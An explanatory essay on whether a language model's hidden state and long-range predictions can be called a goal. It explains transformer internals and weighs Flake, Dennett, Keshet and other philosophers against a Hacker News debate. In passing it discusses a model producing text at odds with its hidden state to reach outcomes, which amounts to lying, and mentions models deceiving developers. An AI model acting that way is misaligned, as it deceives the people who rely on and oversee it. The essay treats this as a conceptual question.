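# Can a Language Model's Hidden State and Long-Range Predictions Be Called a Goal?

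## What a language model computes and where the question comes from

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people tend to describe them in human terms, saying that a model knows something, wants something or is lying. In July 2025, the security researcher Halvar Flake objected to this in *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs*, an essay on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL. He argued that such terms do not apply to mathematical functions.

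The essay *A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* set off a long argument on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One commenter replied that a model has "hidden state" which its words need not reflect, and that it can produce words at odds with that state in order to reach longer-term outcomes ("or predictions, if you prefer"). The commenter asked whether it was too anthropomorphic to call this a lie, or to think a model's "hidden state and its long term predictions amount to a kind of goal", and answered, "Maybe it is". But the commenter objected that replacing the old words would require new ones with "almost 1:1 correspondence to concepts from human agency and behavior", and that hardly anyone would understand the resulting jargon. The commenter preferred to keep the familiar vocabulary, while admitting that it is "still a bit misleading".

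Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) takes its examples from the field's own vocabulary, in which people call a confident false answer a "hallucination" and describe a model that gives inconsistent answers as "confused". Most of this happens automatically, and many people do not notice how often they do it. Such attributions are not mistaken by definition. People used the word "memory" for a human ability long before they applied it to computers, and nobody now thinks it is a mistake to say that a laptop has memory. So the commenter could grant that "goal" is an anthropomorphic word and still ask whether it is true of a language model. The answer depends in part on what "hidden state" and "predictions" refer to.

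### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network, which takes a text and predicts what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, and replaces each token with its number on the list. Llama 3.1 8B is an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its list has 128,256 tokens, according to *VASAE* (2026), a paper on labelling the information inside such models. The model looks up a vector for each token, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a row of 4,096 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "it" is the same in every sentence.

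The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, describes each position in the text as having its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and each layer as adding something to it. A layer has two main parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network, which then works on each position's vector separately.

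Attention works by comparison. From the vector at each position, the layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it multiplies that position's query with the key of every position j up to and including i, which gives one score for each:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the value vectors. Positions after i get a weight of zero, so information flows only from left to right. A real layer makes many of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own learned weights.

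Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired", and to the road if it continues "was too wide". A model that has processed the sentence only up to "it" cannot determine which is meant. Attention uses the vectors for both nouns to compute the new vector at "it", which may contain information about both.

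The model uses only the vector at the last position at the top of the stack to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. In a later draft of their book, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work through this calculation for the text "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words. The last column of the table gives the training penalty for each word if it comes next.

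| Next word | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Loss if this word comes next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | 0.82 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | 1.11 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | 1.90 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | 2.53 |

The forward pass outputs only a list of probabilities, so a separate procedure has to pick the next token. The simplest procedure, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token, but the resulting text is generic and repetitive. Systems usually sample instead, drawing the token at random according to the model's probabilities. Most systems adjust these probabilities first. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" below one makes the likely tokens even more likely, as the fourth column shows. The system then adds the chosen token to the text and runs another forward pass on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a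 token that marks the end.

The random draw happens after the network has finished computing, so the hidden state before the draw can hold at most the odds of "all" against "the". If "the" is drawn, the next pass has to continue from "the".

### From the next token to a whole text

Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

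Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model gives "all" a probability of .44, and once "all" is in the text, it gives "the" a probability of .77. The continuation "all the" therefore has a probability of .44 × .77, or about .34.

The formula is an identity of probability theory and doesn't depend on any assumptions about language. A model that supplies next-token probabilities therefore also fixes a probability for every possible continuation, including ones a thousand tokens long, even if no forward pass ever computes anything about the thousandth token. Someone who says that a model "makes long-term predictions" may mean only this. "Long-horizon prediction" refers to a stronger claim, that the hidden state at an early position already contains information about text several or many tokens ahead. Researchers have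 found such information, and one participant in the Hacker News thread pointed to work at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, in which models seemed to plan words in advance.

Training uses the same probabilities. The prediction loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Heintz (2026) explains in a university lecture that the logarithm is used for a practical reason. Training is meant to make the training text as probable as possible, which means maximising a product of many probabilities below one, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. If the training text continues with "all the", the two losses are 0.82 and 0.26. They add up to 1.08, which is the negative logarithm of 0.34, and their average is 0.54. If the text had continued with "that", the loss on this one word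 would have been 2.53. The training software computes the average loss over a batch of text, calculates how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.

During training, the model is given the true text so far, regardless of what it predicted earlier. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. The loss can be computed only where someone has already written the next token. When a chatbot replies to a user, there is no correct continuation to compare the reply with, so the forward pass neither computes nor reduces a loss.

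This first stage produces what developers call a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine", since it continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions. Companies then train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. They often use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own outputs and makes high-scoring ones more probable. People use the resulting post-trained model as an assistant or agent. The last stages of its training rewarded something other than matching existing text.

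### What "hidden state" means

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) defines the last layer's hidden states as the T vectors that a forward pass produces there from a text of T tokens. There is one vector at each position, and it depends only on the tokens up to that point. Researchers use the term in the same way for the layers below. Counting one vector per layer, Llama 3.1 8B computes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers at every position, though a reader sees only one token. A larger model can compute fewer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about fifteen times as many weights, but *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists it with 36 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers, for a total of 103,680 at each position.

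Several people in the Hacker News thread denied that a transformer, the type of network just described, has any hidden state. One wrote that the tokens so far and the fixed weights are the only data that affect the next token, and that intermediate results do not count as state. Another complained that if they did count, a simple program loop would have hidden state in its counter. A third contrasted the transformer with the LSTM, an older design whose state does not belong to any particular item in the text. The other side answered that even the probabilities of the words not chosen are hidden, since nobody can recover them by looking at the text.

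Part of the dispute is over an older meaning of "hidden state." *Attention and the Transformer Architecture*, a set of lecture notes (Minneker, 2026), first uses the term when discussing the LSTM, a recurrent network. Such a network goes through a text one token at a time and updates its hidden state at each step. Transformers have no single vector of that sort, but they do store keys and values for earlier tokens. Because attention never takes in later positions, a new token leaves these keys and values unchanged, so the software keeps them in memory in the key-value cache. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, the cache takes up 136 kilobytes per token.

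Is the cache a state that the text does not contain? A commenter in another Hacker News thread, miven, described it as state that survives from token to token and keeps growing. Somebody replied that one could presumably switch it off, recompute everything at each step, and get the same output. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, ran that comparison on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion weights. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token so that no random draw could interfere. All six models produced identical text both ways, and took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache. (A cleverer scheme, in which they rebuilt the keys from stored vectors, failed in those layers of Gemma that attend only to a window of recent tokens. Plain recomputation from the text worked there too.)

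Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) generalize the objectors' point in *State over Tokens*, arguing that the sequence of tokens is the only thing that persists from one forward pass to the next. They compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard by adding one word each time.

The whiteboard analogy accurately describes what persists, but it understates what the next pass can use. The person returns to only the words on the board, while a transformer about to produce its hundredth token has the keys and values for all ninety-nine earlier positions, in every layer. It makes no difference whether the software stored these or recomputed them, because, as Levy and colleagues say, they are exactly the same. The person would have to relive every earlier interval, with the same thoughts, to have the equivalent information. If the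 vectors at position 20 contain information about a word that will appear at position 60, the pass that produces token 40 can use it.

So the objectors are right that the text and the weights determine everything that reaches the next pass, but this does not show that the transformer has no hidden state. A recurrent network's state, which the term originally named, is also a fixed function of the tokens so far and can be recomputed by running the network again from the first token. If being recomputable disqualified the transformer's vectors, it would disqualify the recurrent network's state too. The transformer differs in that it has a growing collection of vectors, each belonging to a position in the text, instead of a single summary of fixed size that it carries forward.

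Given a language model's weights, one can in principle work out the hidden state from the text and the text from the hidden state. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, for all but a vanishingly small set of weight settings, two different texts never give the same final vector at the last position. They found no exception in billions of comparisons on six models, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs a text exactly from the vectors at its positions. The state is still hidden in the sense that the text does not show it, just as a list of chess moves determines where every piece stands but does not show the board.

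Qasim and colleagues also showed how completely the vectors determine a model's output. They gave a small model the prompt "What language is spoken in France?" and, at one layer, replaced its vectors with those the same model had computed for "What is the capital of Australia?". The model output "Canberra", whichever of its 30 layers they chose. This result was almost inevitable, because in a transformer the text affects the next token only through these vectors. For the same reason, the result is not evidence that any of the vectors represents an outcome far ahead.

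### Three things "goal" may name

The word "goal" could refer to at least three things in a language model, and people often argue about one while thinking of another.

"Goal" may mean the training objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. For a base model this is prediction loss. Developers chose it, and it shapes the weights during training. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from "developers pretrained this model to minimise prediction error" that "all it does is predict tokens", which they call the redescription fallacy. This inference leaves out post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. It is just as much of a leap to infer from the objective that the trained model itself wants low loss.

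"Goal" can also mean a pattern in behaviour, where the output keeps arriving at the same sort of result from different starting points and despite interference. People who use the word this way need not be claiming anything about how the model works internally. One participant in the Hacker News thread described how this leads to arguments. Somebody says that a model wants something, in the same sense as "water wants to go downhill", and a listener takes it as a claim about consciousness and tries to correct it.

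The word "goal" may instead refer to a part of the model's hidden state that represents an outcome and causes the model to produce tokens that lead to it. This is a claim about mechanism, and we can't settle it from the text alone because different internal processes can produce the same text.

Suppose a language model trained to predict the tokens of existing texts, including many detective stories, writes a story in which the butler did it. One could test for a pattern in its behaviour by sampling the story a hundred times, inserting clues against the gardener by hand, and checking whether the butler still turns out to be guilty. If he does, the model's hidden state on the first page might contain a vector that encodes his guilt and affects which clues the model writes. But the clues already on the page might instead make the next incriminating detail probable, one step at a time, without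 anything in the model representing the ending. A model could also have such a vector and still end the story differently, if a randomly sampled token took the plot somewhere else.

The July 2025 comment mixes all three. Its author wrote about processes that "minimize prediction loss", which happens in training, about "longer term outcomes", which concern behaviour, and about the hidden state, which is inside the model. A reader could agree with the author about any one of these and disagree about the other two without contradiction.

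## The view that the word goal does not apply to a mathematical function

Halvar Flake's case against words such as "goal" starts from a geometrical picture of text. In the essay on his blog ADD / XOR / ROL, each token is a point in a space of many dimensions, and a text is a path from point to point. The model takes the last c points of the path, where c is the longest text it can handle, calculates probabilities for the next point and picks one at random. Flake compares this to the video game Snake, with the tail of the path dropping off as the head moves forward. If one also fixes the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, the process no longer involves chance. The model is then a mapping from one path to another, where ℝⁿ is the space of points:

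(ℝⁿ)ᶜ → (ℝⁿ)ᶜ

Training adjusts this mapping until its paths resemble human writing. Humans have written plenty that developers would rather not see a model reproduce. Nobody can define the unwanted paths mathematically, so developers supply examples and counterexamples and nudge the probabilities away from them. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, becomes for Flake a matter of bounding a probability. If U is the set of unwanted texts, developers would like to know

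P(U) = Σ P(s), summed over every text s in U

Each term is easy to compute by multiplying next-token probabilities, but the sum cannot be computed in practice because people can describe "undesirable" only by example and so cannot say exactly which texts belong to U. Even with an exact definition, there would be too many texts to go through one at a time, since the vocabulary of Llama 3.1 8B allows about 10⁵¹¹ different texts of 100 tokens.

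Flake explicitly rules out the word "goal", since his examples of concepts that do not apply to mathematical functions include "harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". He thinks the technology could change the world as much as electrification did, and he does not consider it safe. If someone connects a random sequence generator to a computer's command line, he writes, anything can happen. But he is baffled that people then warn of an "insider threat", as if "the dice you play with had a mind of their own". He finds it as odd to wonder whether a language model will "wake up" as to ask a meteorologist whether a weather simulation will.

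The essay makes two claims about such words. The first is that they do not apply to functions at all, so "this model has a goal" would be false, or perhaps nonsense, whatever anyone found inside the model. The second is that they confuse people, which could be true even if the model did have a goal.

### Whether being a function rules out having goals

Flake wrote the essay after someone objected to an earlier version of his argument that "a brain is just some proteins and currents". The objection is serious because physics also describes a brain with equations, which take its present state and inputs and give its next state, or the probabilities of possible next states. If having such a description ruled out goals, people would have none. One commenter in the Hacker News thread about the ADD / XOR / ROL essay went further and wrote that the relation between each human and all the words they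 will ever say is "obviously a function". This point is weak, since the relation between each stone and its weight is also a function, but it does show that the word "function" is too broad for us to conclude much from it.

Flake answers that humans are different because hundreds of millions of years of selection produced them, and their thought involves an enormous number of neurons, a mix of hormones and constant monitoring of energy levels, and we understand almost nothing about it. These differences are real, and some might matter to whether something has goals. For example, an animal that can starve has a stake in finding food. But none of them distinguishes functions from things that are not functions. The claim that goals require hormones or a risk of starving therefore needs its own argument, and calling a model "only a function" does not supply one.

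A physical process in a data centre produces a language model's text, and the function describes that process in the way that equations describe a brain. One could reply that mathematics describes a brain, whereas a language model is itself a piece of mathematics. This is partly right, since the weights are a list of numbers, and a list of numbers on a disk has no wants. But the list doesn't produce text either until a machine runs the model. Flake's own description of the model, as a recurrence equation that stops producing words "if we don't crank the shaft", implies such a machine.

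The weather simulation is a better argument, because hardly anyone would say that it has goals. But that is because of what meteorologists know about the program, not because it is a function. They wrote its equations, and they know that no part of it represents a landfall three days ahead and pushes the storm towards it. A language model gets its weights from training, and people have to investigate what the resulting network computes. Anyone who uses the comparison to deny that a language model has goals is therefore assuming the result of that investigation. *against llm reductionism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that descriptions of this kind bring in unstated claims that are false or at least not obviously true, for example that models only memorise, or that they do nothing but optimise for success at next-token prediction.

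Flake also argues that anyone with a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to produce a given sequence of words, but that he "cannot begin" to put a number on this for a human. Several people in the Hacker News thread thought this was too pessimistic. One observed that a person is far more likely to say "I haven't been getting that much sleep lately" than "the the the of of of arpeggio halcyon", and that a large collection of text would give decent estimates for many sentences. The same commenter then defended a version of Flake's conclusion by arguing instead that a person's likelihood of complaining about sleep depends on how they have been sleeping, whereas a model's depends only on the words in its input.

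If neuroscientists could compute these probabilities for a person from a complete brain scan, nobody would conclude that the person had stopped wanting things, since the person's wants would be among the facts that made some sentences more probable than others. The same reasoning applies to the detective story in which the butler did it. To compute the probability of that ending, software has to run the network over the story. If a vector on the first page encodes the butler's guilt and affects later words, the calculation uses that vector, although the model could have arrived at the same probability in some other way. So a computable probability does not rule out goals, though it does mean that one can predict a given sequence without mentioning them. No such calculation is available for the total probability of all unwanted texts, which Flake wants to bound.

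Someone who uses "goal" for a pattern in behaviour can restate the claim in Flake's terms, as one about paths: from a wide range of beginnings, including some with planted clues against the gardener, most of the probability falls on endings in which the butler is guilty. Flake could accept this as a fact about the function and still refuse to call it a goal. The claim about mechanism is that a part of the hidden state represents the ending and brings it about. Flake's terms cannot express this claim because they leave out the steps inside the network, so his picture gives no reason for or against it.

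### Arguments from meaning and choice

Some philosophers deny that language models have goals for reasons that do not depend on the word "function". For example, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models cannot have the right kind.

Their main example is a speaker, Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they assume she is talking about that kind of bat. Most people would still judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though all her listeners naturally took it to mean something else.

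Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow Sita's intention to be "implicit", so she need not think about it or even be able to put it into words. By "implicit" they mean a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. Sita intends to say that a flying mammal is stuck in the window if her thought that one is stuck there explains why she says the sentence. This is a weak requirement, and it resembles the idea of a hidden state that represents an outcome and causes the tokens that lead to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye nevertheless think that language models do not meet it.

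The first is that a model gives "bat" the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so no vector could settle which one the model means. This is true only of the model's initial vectors. Attention then adjusts each vector based on the preceding words, so "bat" will have a different vector after "the cave was full of guano" than after "he walked out to the crease". Without context, a human reader could not tell the two meanings apart either.

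A second reason is that nothing in a transformer identifies its vectors as standing for language, since the same architecture can process images, proteins or brain scans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this with a thought experiment about a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so nothing inside the model would depend on what the words meant.

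This argument is stronger, but it is hard to limit to machines. People write that bats fly at night because bats do. For the statistics to stay the same while "bat" meant something else, speakers of English* would need something else in their world that flies at night and hangs upside down in caves. A human brain that received the same nerve signals in both worlds would also develop the same connections. The thought experiment may show that a system's internal workings do not by themselves determine what its words refer to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept something close to this for people. In their example, Lucy can refer to the mathematician Peano after reading a single false sentence about him, as long as she implicitly intends to use the name as others do.

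The third reason, from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, is that language models are trained to predict tokens "from start to finish", so if they have implicit intentions at all, "they intend to predict the masked token". But this leaves out reinforcement learning, and even for a base model, inferring what it intends from how it was trained is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. There is also no masked token to predict during a conversation.

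Even if the argument succeeds, and a model that writes "rabbit" does not refer to rabbits, the model could still have a state that stands for the token "rabbit" and makes it end a line of verse with that token. Such a goal would concern only text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion would matter much more for the claim that a model wants to help a patient or deceive its developers, since those goals are about people.

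*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) starts from a related distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. Intentionality is the philosophers' term for being about something, and it covers beliefs and perceptions as well as intentions. When a person sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog, and it has that meaning for the person. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality; others call it original. A thermometer that displays 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people built it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person who thinks there is a dog when there isn't one is mistaken, while a thermometer that displays 22°C in an 18°C room is broken rather than mistaken.

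Keshet puts language models in the same category as the thermometer. He adds that they lack "self-attributed action", the ability to treat what one does as one's own and to answer for it. A person who intends to keep a promise can later recognise that they kept it or broke it. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, but it cannot reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. Keshet thinks the random draw does not change this, because it makes an output unpredictable without making anyone its author.

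He is right about the draw, but its relevance to goals is limited. A darts player with a shaky hand still aims at the board, and the shaking is no part of the aim. If a language model has anything like an aim, it is in the hidden state before the draw, and the draw can only disturb it. With greedy decoding, there is no draw at all. (Keshet also writes that training does not involve sampling, which holds for prediction training but not for reinforcement learning.)

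Keshet concludes that language models are not morally responsible for what they write. His standards suit that conclusion but are too demanding for goals in general. Most people would say that a cat stalking a bird has a goal, though nobody expects the cat to answer for its conduct or to regard any principle as binding. So one can agree with Keshet about responsibility and still think that a model has goals. Only the thermometer part of his argument bears on goals. If a state is about a later word only because researchers interpret it that way, then calling it the model's goal attributes the researchers' interpretation to the model.

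Whether that is so depends on what makes intentionality intrinsic. Keshet allows that a physical process might produce intrinsic intentionality, but he takes no position on how. He considers the reply from functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not what it is made of. He answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists usually also care about how internal states affect one another. A vector that encodes a later word may affect every word before that word, whether or not a researcher ever looks at the vector, whereas a thermometer's reading has no further effect inside the thermometer. Keshet could say that the vector still means nothing to the model, but he would then need to explain what more is required.

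### Whether the word is unhelpful

The claim that "goal" is an unhelpful word needs much less philosophy. Giancotti, in *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking*, a response to Flake and the Hacker News thread, compares the dispute with one that biologists have had for 150 years. They agree that eyes evolved without any intention, but disagree about whether to say that eyes evolved "so that" animals could see. Darwin thought "natural selection" was in some respects a bad term because it seemed to imply conscious choice, but he expected this to stop bothering readers once they were a little familiar with the term. Other biologists treated any mention of purpose as almost taboo. Someone coined the word "teleonomy" for purpose without conscious intention, but half a century later it is still not widely used. This gives some support to the commenter who doubted that anyone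 would adopt a new vocabulary for language models.

The economist Brad DeLong makes a practical objection of this kind. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co*, DeLong (2025) responded to an enthusiastic account of research that found candidate rhyme words in Claude's hidden state before the model began the line. He wrote that language models are "still much too simple" for words like "planning" to be useful. In his title he calls them kernel smoothers, which are statistical methods that estimate an unknown value by averaging known values from similar cases. Unlike Flake, DeLong allows that such words could be useful for a more complicated function. He was judging the models of April 2025, and later models would need a new judgement.

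In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, published in a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery in April 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned his colleagues about the "wishful mnemonic", a name that records what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the central passage, in which his two examples are "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". McDermott wrote that a researcher who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead himself most of all. He recommended calling the loop G0034 instead, and then seeing whether one could convince anybody that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

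McDermott's advice puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the word "goal", but it leaves open whether some programs have goals. The programmers he wrote about named a data structure before it had done anything, whereas interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, find a vector that already exists and then decide what to call it. They can still follow his advice by calling the vector V0034 and listing what they know about it: at which position it appears, which later word it predicts, and what happens to the text if they remove it. They could then ask a sceptical colleague whether a vector with these properties is a goal. To answer, the colleague would need a definition of "goal", which McDermott doesn't supply.

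Formal definitions also cause problems. The same blog post quotes Phil Agre, who argued in the 1990s that the practical purpose of AI research was to build systems "whose operation can be narrated using intentional vocabulary". In his account, researchers would take a word such as "planning", define it formally and build something that fitted the definition. If anyone objected that this was not really planning, they would invite the critic to formalise the word better and get a system working. Agre thought this habit made methods seem more widely applicable than they were, because the word kept its ordinary meaning alongside the narrow technical one. He did not accuse the researchers of deliberate deception.

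In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng tried to measure how common anthropomorphic language has become. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a phrase like "the model", and counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if this happened in at least one sentence. Among computer science papers that mention language models, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. The count does not measure whether any of the sentences were mistaken.

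Ibrahim and Cheng mainly argue that assumptions borrowed from human psychology narrow what researchers try. For instance, many researchers assumed that a model should reason in words, as a person thinking aloud might. Hao and colleagues (2024) instead fed the last hidden state back into the network as the next input, without first turning it into a token. In studies of deception, Ibrahim and Cheng see a risk that researchers will treat a false statement in one context as evidence of an intention to deceive or of a lasting trait of the model. They prefer to describe the model as playing a role, which directs attention to the prompt, the training data and the effects of reinforcement learning.

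It's a reasonable worry, although suspecting a goal can also lead to better experiments. Giancotti quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal on chimpanzees that seem to give false alarms to distract others from stolen food. De Waal argues that once observers suspect deception, they can work out what would demonstrate it and look for that. A researcher who suspects that a model is aiming at a particular ending could do the same, by changing the prompt and the hidden state and checking whether the model still reaches that ending. Ibrahim and Cheng would not object to this, since they write that they do not want to eliminate anthropomorphic concepts, and they take no side on whether language models have agency.

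## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. This definition of a goal does not mention a system's internal parts, such as the vectors inside a language model.

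Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with two others, which the philosopher Keith Frankish explains in *What are large language models doing?* (2024). Someone who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics, which works for anything in principle but is practical only for fairly simple systems. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what engineers or evolution designed it to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance is useful when neither of these works well. If a thirsty animal can see a pool, an observer can predict that it will go there by attributing to it a desire to drink and a belief that the pool contains water. The observer cannot predict the exact route, and will have to revise the prediction if the animal has also noticed a lion at the pool.

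### Whether a useful description is also true

A useful description may still be false. Sailors can navigate well by pretending that the stars turn around the Earth. So one might accept that the intentional stance predicts a language model's behaviour and still hold that the model only behaves as if it had goals.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, responded by asking what makes any pattern real. He starts with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so the picture shows five black bars. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the dots that break it takes far fewer if there are few exceptions. For Dennett, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description. As random errors are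 added to the picture, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule no longer shortens the description, and the pattern is gone.

He then applies all three stances to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on turns on or stays on, a cell with exactly two keeps its state, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Predicting the grid by applying this rule to each cell is the physical stance, and its predictions are always right. People who watch the grid soon notice objects in it, such as the glider, a group of five cells that moves diagonally, and the eater, which destroys gliders. Predicting with gliders and eaters is the design stance, which is quicker but fails if stray cells get in the way. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer out of such parts, so a large enough grid could play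 chess against itself. An observer who knew this could take the intentional stance and predict the next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

This example bears on Halvar Flake's claim that words like "goal" do not apply to mathematical functions. The Game of Life is clearly a function. Its one rule is far simpler than a language model, nothing about it is hidden or random, and an observer who never thought of chess could still predict everything it does, only more slowly. Dennett nevertheless thinks that the chess player's aims are as real as the black bars. Flake could reply that this stretches the word "real", but he would still have to explain why predictions about chess turn out to be right. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose followers also see elaborate patterns in events, but he writes that nobody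 has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others.

### Beliefs and desires in language models

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald apply a view of this kind, which they call interpretationism, to language models. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions that cover many different circumstances and that people can easily work out. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to use, but we can tell when an apple wants to fall only by watching it fall, and gravity predicts far more. "She wants a coffee" is less accurate than a calculation from atomic physics, but a friend can use it, and it predicts that she will stop wanting coffee after several cups.

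Suppose someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to describe Lu. The model might write that Lu does research, teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would involve the training data and the weights, and nobody could use it to predict the answer. It is much easier to predict the answer by assuming that the model believes Lu is a professor and has some general beliefs about professors. Attributing beliefs would help less with an n-gram model, an older kind of program that chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in the data, because people can see fairly directly why it produced a particular word. Interpretationists can also deny that ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, had beliefs, even if it fooled somebody for an hour. If ELIZA looked up its replies in a table, people who knew this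 could predict its mistakes much better than they could by attributing beliefs to it.

This argument does not require a language model to be conscious or intelligent, or to have a particular neuron for each belief. Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many views spiders and fish also have beliefs and desires, without being superintelligent. They argue that people who accept interpretationism have good grounds for attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models, but they do not claim that interpretationism is correct.

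Lederman and Mahowald also argue from new names. A language model can invent a name, such as "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, and use it to refer to him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it, so they count such cases as some evidence that language models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that language models lack the intentions that meaning requires, would instead conclude that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody. The example makes it harder to hold both that the name refers and that the model intends nothing, but it doesn't settle which claim to give up.

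Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work for beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. They asked for a probability in some questions and a decision in others, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. If a model has a degree of belief about a patient, a single number should account for all its answers about that patient. The researchers estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict others. For the most capable models, the predictions put the answers in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also tended to decide differently when the researchers reworded the same choice as a bet.

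This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to the model is useful, but it is little evidence about goals. In twelve of the thirteen decision questions, the researchers told the model what to aim for. For instance, they stated how much worse it would be to miss a sick patient than to test a healthy one. A model that followed these instructions would do well even if it had no goal of its own.

In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, a reply to Flake, the blogger Sean Goedecke accepts Flake's description of how language models work but gives two reasons for using human terms. The first is that companies post-train their models to write as one helpful person might, and the models end up with recognisable personalities. A user who hears that OpenAI's model 4o is "more obsequious" than its o3 learns from two words what to expect. Goedecke sees no need to say instead that 4o more often produces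 text that a human reader would find obsequious, just as people don't need to mention the script whenever they talk about a character in a television series. His second reason is moral. People have often been too quick to deny that others have an inner life, as Descartes did with animals, so Goedecke thinks they should err on the side of empathy.

Only the reason about personalities supports the claim that language models have goals in Dennett's sense. It also suggests that the intentional stance should work better on post-trained models than on base models, which can continue a text as any kind of person might. The moral reason may justify being polite to a chatbot, but the harm of wrongly denying that something has goals is not evidence that it has them.

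### Frankish's puzzle about wanting to communicate

Frankish tried out the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking where the novelist Balzac was married. The model answered that it was in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It then wrote that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader called Sally who wants to see where her favourite author, Balzac, got married should go there. Frankish thinks that one could have predicted these answers only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. (In another trial it answered "Paris", so the belief was not very stable.)

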